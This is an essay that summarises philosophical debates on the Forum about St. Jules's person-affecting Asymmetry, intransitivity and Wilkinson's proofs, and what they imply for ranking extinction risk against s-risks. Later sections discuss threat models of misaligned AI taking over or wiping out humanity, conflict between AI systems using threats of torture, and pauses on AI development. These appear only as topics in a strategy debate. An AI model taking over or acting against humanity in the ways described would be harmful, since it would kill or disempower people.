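So D is better than B, and B is better than A, but D isn't better than A. This simple version keeps the intuitive claim that B is better than A, but it violates transitivity, which would require D to be better than A. Whether an option is permissible also depends on what else is available. We may choose either A or D if they are the only options, but only D is permissible if B is also available.

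### His replies

St. Jules said he was "certainly giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives". He thinks he can still rank outcomes, but the ranking depends on which options are being compared. He considers the principle's name misleading, because an alternative isn't irrelevant if a well-motivated theory explains why it makes a difference.

He found Mogensen's example "pretty compelling" as an argument against the existence of "the good", a single ranking of outcomes that doesn't depend on any particular point of view. He goes back and forth on whether such a ranking exists, but doesn't think the answer matters much. He treats whether something is better or worse for someone as primary, and sees ethics as managing the trade-offs between these perspectives.

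Mogensen replied that outcomes don't have to be options. We can ask whether it would be better if an additional happy person happened to exist without anyone choosing it, and then there is no set of options for the answer to depend on. If it would be better, it's hard to see why it should stop being better when someone brings it about. Mogensen had made a similar objection to Johann Frick in a footnote to *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023).

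St. Jules answered that he would compare outcomes by the same person-affecting rules whether or not anyone chose them, and that he doesn't think the additional happy person makes things better in either case. This answers the second half of the objection. The first half is harder to answer because a person making a choice has a definite list of options and nature does not. If D is permissible alongside A in one comparison but rules A out in another, St. Jules has to say which comparison counts when nobody is choosing, or accept that there is no answer. His doubts about "the good" suggest that he could accept that there is none.

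Mogensen finds the Asymmetry much more plausible as a claim about what we ought to do than as a claim about which outcomes are better. St. Jules wasn't sure how important this distinction is. It may not matter much for his views on extinction, because if we have no duty to create happy people, that would already remove much of the longtermist reason to prevent extinction.

Another commenter, OscarD, asked how he could be almost certain of the Asymmetry when population ethics is so difficult. St. Jules replied that he doesn't believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and that his confidence is a prediction about what he would still accept after ideal reflection. The Asymmetry is one of his strongest intuitions, so when it conflicts with others, he would rather give up the others. His position is therefore hard to refute by counterexample, but people with different intuitions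 have little reason to adopt it.

Lukas Gloor, whom St. Jules thanks for feedback on several of his posts, defended him by rejecting the step from C to D. Gloor agrees that we should prefer D if the people in C already exist. But if nobody exists yet, he argues, there is no fact about what possible people want, because it is still undecided who they will be. Some people are grateful to have been born, while others with equally good lives don't regard their birth as a benefit. Gloor therefore thinks that either choice is defensible and that no single ranking covers both existing and possible people.

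Gloor also gave an example of why the available options matter. In the example, it is acceptable for poor parents to have a child who will grow up in hardship if they can expect the child's life to be worth living, but it is wrong for a millionaire to raise a child in the same hardship, because the child could easily have had more. In *Population ethics without axiology*, Gloor develops this into a framework that doesn't rely on an axiology, a general theory of which outcomes are good. Under this framework, we should mainly do what existing people want, and also give some weight to the interests of possible people where this isn't very demanding.

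Gloor's position is weaker than St. Jules's. Gloor allows that if we could create happy people without sacrificing anything or risking any suffering, it might be bad not to, since some possible people would want to exist. St. Jules sees no reason to create them for their own sake even then.

### What it costs to reject the total view

In *How to neglect the long term* (2023), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson proves that anyone who denies that a better future can outweigh a better present must also give up some very plausible principles. Suppose an okay life has a value of 0 and a great life a value of 1. In one outcome, a present person has a great life and two future people have okay lives (1, 0, 0). In the other, the present person has an okay life and two different future people have great lives (0, 1, 1).

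If it doesn't matter who has which life, the second outcome is as good as one in which the first three people have 1, 1 and 0. That is better than 1, 0 and 0, because one person gains and nobody loses. By transitivity, the outcome with the better future is better. Wilkinson gets the same result without assuming that identities are irrelevant, as long as any two outcomes with the same number of people can be ranked as better, worse or equal.

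Wilkinson's result supports part of what St. Jules says. On a wide view, the better future can outweigh the better present, which his argument requires if our descendants are to have priority. Weak actualism permits either outcome, so the result counts against using it alone.

Appealing to uncertainty doesn't easily solve the problem either. Wilkinson starts with a great future that is certain, then slightly lowers its probability and makes the people in it vastly better off. He repeats this until the chance of any improvement is one in a thousand. Someone who accepts the first outcome but rejects the last gamble must give up transitivity or hold that avoiding a tiny extra risk can be worth passing up a gain of any size.

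All these proofs treat "better than" as a fixed relation between two outcomes or gambles. St. Jules can avoid their conclusions because he thinks the ranking depends on which options are available. The drawback is that he can't always say which of two futures is better until he knows what else was possible, and a third option that nobody should choose can change the answer, as A+ does in Huemer's example.

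Wilkinson extends the results to futures with larger populations by adding a principle called Benign Excellent Addition. Under this principle, if a population has improved, also adding an extremely happy person leaves it at least as good as it was before. Supporters of the Asymmetry may find even this hard to accept. Mogensen shows that neutral additions can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. Suppose one person has a wellbeing of 5, and we could raise it to 6 while adding a second person at 1. Two people at 5 each would be better than that outcome, but by neutrality they are no better than the original person alone. So the outcome with 6 and 1 isn't better than the original either, even though the first person gains and the second has a life worth living. Mogensen warns that this could make it hard to argue for human survival on other grounds, such as the value of culture or knowledge,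 because the happy lives that come with survival might cancel out those benefits.

In Wilkinson's extended proofs, however, both outcomes include future people. The larger population comes out better partly because its members are better off than the people who would otherwise have lived. If humanity goes extinct, there are no such people to compare them with, and Benign Excellent Addition implies only that adding happy people doesn't make things worse. Someone could accept all of Wilkinson's principles, agree that we should make the future better, and still deny that a future with happy people is better than one with no people.

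## Since March 2025: extinction, s-risks and AI priorities

In March 2025 the Forum held a debate week on whether reducing the chance of our extinction does more good, at the margin, than improving the futures in which we survive. St. Jules thought it did not. He wrote in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where users explained their votes, that preventing extinction mainly seems to benefit the billions of people who would otherwise die. If we survive, the welfare of an astronomical number of future moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally) could be at stake, and he would put them first because there are so many more of them.

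### Comparing the two priorities

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that 10¹³ individuals will live in the future if we survive (both numbers are invented). One project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Another cuts the risk of a future in which 1% of lives are bad, also by 0.1 percentage points. The projects have the following expected effects.

| Project | Existing people saved | Future lives added | Bad lives prevented |
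|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 8 million | 10 billion | – |
| Improve the future | – | – | 100 million |

On the total view, reducing extinction risk is better unless preventing one bad life is worth more than creating about 100 good ones. On the Asymmetry, we have no reason to create the 10 billion added lives, so we compare saving 8 million existing people with preventing 100 million miserable lives. If preventing a miserable life matters as much as saving an existing person, improving the future is better unless it is less than 8% as tractable as reducing extinction risk.

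The threshold also depends on the size of the future. With 10¹² future individuals, it rises from 8% to 80%. With fewer than 800 billion, reducing extinction risk is the better project even if the two are equally tractable.

The comparison also assumes that good lives can offset bad ones, which matters because some of the 10 billion added lives may be miserable. If the chance of the bad future is 10%, reducing extinction risk adds 10 million bad lives in expectation. On a strict, antinatalist Asymmetry, nothing offsets these lives, and they outnumber the 8 million people saved, so the project does more harm than good.

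Another user in the thread had called the far future negative on average, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, asked why that user didn't try to increase the risk of extinction. The user answered that this would be hard without lying or killing people. St. Jules added that someone could defend the view that reducing extinction risk is harmful or highly ambiguous in value, and that persuading others to stop doing work you think is harmful doesn't seem to break any good norms. He did not say that he himself thought reducing extinction risk was harmful.

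### Human extinction and AI takeover

The debate statement was about total extinction rather than human extinction, so an AI that killed every human and then settled space would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out at Tremlett's symposium that most AI safety work therefore counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. He suggested that people choose between four aims: making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely.

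This distinction narrows the practical disagreement with St. Jules. An AI takeover could kill 8 billion people, and it could also determine how an enormous number of later minds live. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people can still put AI safety first for both reasons. The Asymmetry has more effect on the priority of preventing asteroid impacts or engineered pandemics, which might leave no civilisation behind.

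Estimates of the chance of total extinction differ widely. At the symposium, MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at 1–5%, meaning that humans and most other mammals die out and no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again. In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, he gave a less than 1% chance that any event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. Colbourn thinks that, without a moratorium, a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with ours) is about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere this century. He doubts that the AI itself would matter morally. MacAskill thinks that if AI takes over, there is at least an 80% chance that many AIs will be conscious.

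MacAskill also expects humanity to survive a loss of control over AI. He argued in 2026 that sustaining some humans would take only a tiny fraction of the Solar System's resources, so an AI would need only a slight motive to do it. This is plausible, but humanity could survive even if nearly everyone died. For the 8 billion existing people in St. Jules's argument, the number of deaths matters more than whether a few humans remain.

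### Aliens

St. Jules said that alien civilisations complicate the question, because our descendants might help them, fight them, or use resources that they would otherwise have used. Maxime Riché, another participant in the symposium, proposed that other civilisations would claim most of the resources we could reach and would produce about as much value with them as we would. If so, he thought, preventing extinction could be 75–90% less valuable to longtermists. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, objected that we can steer only our own civilisation. MacAskill thought the reduction could be a factor of ten at most, and that our prospects might be better or worse than an average civilisation's.

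Aliens make human survival less important on the total view but could make it more important on St. Jules's view. If aliens would use the resources in our absence, we are comparing two populations rather than happy people with no people, and the wide person-affecting views he cited allow us to prefer the population with better lives.

Suppose 84% of the 10 billion lives added in the example take the place of alien lives. Survival then prevents 84 million bad lives if such lives are one percentage point rarer among our descendants than among the aliens, and adds 84 million if they are one point more common. Either figure is over ten times the number of existing people saved, so this consideration could easily outweigh the others. But nobody knows which civilisation would treat its members better, so we can't tell whether it favours preventing extinction.

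### Can we improve the far future?

Many people voted for extinction work in the debate week because they doubted that anyone can predictably improve the far future. Mogensen made this objection at the symposium, arguing that extinction lasts forever but values and institutions keep changing, so later events may erase the effects of our efforts. He saw lock-in, an event that fixes values or institutions for a very long time, as the main exception.

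MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive, and star systems might be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

In the example, improving the future is the better option only if the effects reach at least 8% of future lives, or 800 billion people. At ten billion lives per century, the effects would have to last for 8,000 years, which is longer than any state has lasted. It is hard to believe they would last that long without lock-in.

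MacAskill also argued that extinction work will attract more support from people who aren't longtermists. The US government values preventing a death at about $10 million. From this, he calculated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett objected that officials use the figure to choose between much smaller safety measures, so we can learn little from it about extinction. MacAskill's broader point doesn't depend on the figure. Most people want to stay alive, while very few work on how our descendants will use other star systems, so one more person may achieve more by working on the second problem.

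St. Jules also argued that one person may have a better chance of slightly changing future values than of determining whether we go extinct. We either go extinct or we don't, and any one person is very unlikely to make the difference, while values can vary by degrees. A slight change in values would still have astronomical effects if it lasted. This argument should appeal to people who ignore very small probabilities, but it also depends on lock-in.

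St. Jules doubts that people will come to agree on morality in general, and he expects lasting disagreement about population ethics. But if no one locks in their values first, he suspects that people will increasingly agree that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so takes little sacrifice. This suggests that work on future suffering matters most where prevention would take large sacrifices or lock-in comes early.

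### Tyler John on s-risks

John also wanted to prioritise improving the future, but he gave s-risks low priority. He expected our descendants to use very little of their energy in ways that cause suffering, whether accidentally or intentionally. He was more worried that they would waste almost all of their potential. He estimated that a spacefaring civilisation would achieve about a millionth of the value it could. On that estimate, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of making the best use of 1% of the universe would be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction.

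The fact that suffering is a small share of the future is a weaker reason to focus on other things under the Asymmetry than under the total view. If one in 10,000 of the 10¹³ future lives is bad, there are a billion bad lives, and under the Asymmetry, creating more good lives does not compete with reducing that suffering.

John was less comfortable with extreme cases. Maximising suffering sounded awful to him but maximising pleasure left him unmoved, and he asked St. Jules how asymmetric he thought pleasure and suffering were. St. Jules was almost certain that creating moral patients has no benefit in itself, but had no settled view on trading suffering against pleasure within lives that will exist anyway. He suggested that John's reaction might come from the intense desires involved in suffering, or from value being more complex than disvalue.

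This makes "suffering-focused" an easily misunderstood description of St. Jules, although he has used it himself. In a footnote to *Better difference-making views* (2024), he wrote that efforts to change people's diets probably increase the number of wild land animals, and that this is bad "because I'm suffering-focused". That judgement is about creating more animals, and the Asymmetry is enough to support it if their lives are bad on balance. The label fits his priority on preventing miserable lives, but he hasn't committed himself to giving suffering more weight than pleasure within a life.

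The object view also limits which suffering counts. In *Some implications of radical empathy* (2025), St. Jules suggests that grief might not count against a person's life unless they mind the grief itself, and not only the death they are grieving.

### Would a moratorium reduce s-risks?

Colbourn told St. Jules at the symposium that they didn't have to choose between survival and preventing suffering. He argued that a global moratorium on superintelligence would protect us for at least the next decade or so, reduce the s-risks from AI, and leave time to prevent s-risks caused by humans, such as factory farming in space.

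St. Jules agreed that this seemed true but wasn't convinced that a moratorium was the best way to reduce s-risks at the margin. He cited Magnus Vinding's 2024 article on AI pauses. Vinding agreed with supporters of a pause that preventing horrific AI-controlled futures is urgent, but thought preventing horrific human-controlled futures was roughly as urgent. Colbourn objected that Vinding hadn't justified treating the two as equal, because a superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity and could cause suffering on a much larger scale.

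Colbourn's objection works if we compare a superintelligence with humans who don't have one. But humans who controlled a superintelligence could cause suffering on the same scale. A moratorium would prevent both kinds of future while it lasted, so its value would depend on how it ended and who controlled AI afterwards.

St. Jules worried that a pause in AI development could give more groups time to catch up on research and build data centres and power supplies. Once it ended, more developers could compete to build the most advanced AI, which might make conflict between powerful AI systems more likely. Such conflict could cause vast suffering if, for example, one side used threats of torture against another.

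Colbourn replied that he wanted a taboo strong enough to make research on superintelligence as rare as research on eugenics. He also said that no realistic moratorium would end without a global consensus that the remaining risk was acceptable. St. Jules asked whether one country could leave the moratorium and others follow, and whether we should trust even a global consensus to judge s-risks well. Colbourn answered that if the superpowers took part, they could enforce it against everyone else. He conceded that a consensus might misjudge s-risks but thought it would be far better than the present situation.

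Colbourn's answer covers small countries but not a superpower that changes its mind. St. Jules's worry applies mainly to a temporary or poorly enforced pause, and he did not estimate how much such a pause would increase the risk of conflict. He asked for a fuller analysis of how a pause could backfire but did not oppose one outright.

In April 2026, Forum users were still debating when to pause AI development. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued for pausing immediately, because waiting would permanently lose chances to influence the early stages of the transition to advanced AI. Another thought an international pause might be ten times as useful in two years, when AI could help more with the problems. Waiting would also give more developers time to catch up before the pause began, so St. Jules's worry doesn't clearly favour either side.

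### Backfire risks

In *Better difference-making views*, St. Jules had already examined how people should respond to the risk of making things worse. People who are averse to risk in the difference they make compare each action with a default, usually doing nothing, and give more weight to outcomes worse than the default than to better ones. Formally, they choose the action A with the highest expected value of u(A − D), where D is the default and u is a function that increases more and more slowly.

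This can make doing nothing look best for no good reason. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, and a tornado strikes in the first if we do nothing and in the second if we act. The chance of a tornado is 50% either way, but acting makes things one unit better in the first situation and one unit worse in the second. If we count losses double, the average effect of acting is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so doing nothing looks better.

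Almost anything we do could have large, unpredictable effects on the far future, so this attitude could rule out nearly every attempt to improve it. It also discourages people from changing one another's plans. If a funder's project could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, persuading the funder to drop it risks losing the good result. The same reasoning would count against persuading longtermists to leave extinction work, even for someone who thinks it is as likely to do harm as good.

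St. Jules is quite sympathetic to this kind of caution but rejects the standard version. One alternative is to give less than proportional weight to both very large gains and very large losses, which tends to support work with more immediate benefits. Another is to treat each option in turn as the default.

The second alternative can favour gambles. Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble almost always saves one life fewer than the certain option, but there is a tiny chance that the certain option saves 999,999 fewer than the gamble. A risk-averse person gives that larger shortfall enormous weight, so they prefer the gamble overall. This kind of risk aversion could therefore support longtermism even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

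St. Jules also considered using a randomly chosen option as the default. In a comment on 1 April 2026, he noted that if the options are tiny actions, such as small muscle contractions, choosing among them at random achieves nothing, so in practice the default would again be doing nothing, which he had been trying to avoid. Most of his alternatives also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as his population ethics does. The alternatives don't settle whether to work on extinction, because the answer depends on which version we choose.

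### Better Futures and the debate in 2026

In August 2025, MacAskill developed his case for improving the future in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. The series approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026), a Forum copy of one of the essays, defines S as the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and F as the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Such a loss could come from extinction or from other causes.

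Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of survival (S) is 75% and that the value of the future if we survive (F) is 20% of the best possible. The expected value is then 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 20%, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 75%. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill concludes that improving the future and increasing the chance of survival have similar priority, because improving the future has greater scale and is more neglected but is probably less tractable.

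St. Jules favours the same kind of work for a different reason. Under the formula, survival with happy people is better than a future with no people. He denies this, except for the benefit to people already alive. MacAskill also counts as a loss the happy lives that a merely decent civilisation fails to create, whereas St. Jules sees no loss in failing to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. They would agree about protecting digital minds from mistreatment, but not about creating as many happy ones as possible.

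The series also doesn't discuss futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that leaving them out kept the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant. They matter to the formula because if F is negative, increasing S lowers the expected value. They matter even more for St. Jules, since preventing bad lives is the clearest reason he recognises for shaping a future population.

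In May 2026, Hutchinson observed that longtermists had shifted their focus away from extinction and towards risks such as a small group using AI to seize power. She thought this was partly because aligning AI looked more promising than before, and partly because AI progress had been slow enough for people to plan how to control advanced AI but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She also mentioned the state of US politics. MacAskill reported that the 16 respondents to his survey at a February 2026 meeting on existential security ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He acknowledged that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

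Matthew Rendall suggested in a comment that longtermists might have become less confident that survival is desirable because they were paying more attention to s-risks and wild animal suffering. Hutchinson doubted this. She replied that longtermists had discussed both topics for years, and that the strongest arguments about s-risks seemed to concern misaligned AI rather than humans holding power. Greater concern about s-risks would therefore be an odd reason to switch focus from AI takeover to human power grabs. The reasons she gave also don't depend on the Asymmetry, so the shift is not evidence that longtermists have come to share St. Jules's view. St. Jules took no part in the discussion, and his latest Forum post at the time was from January 2025.
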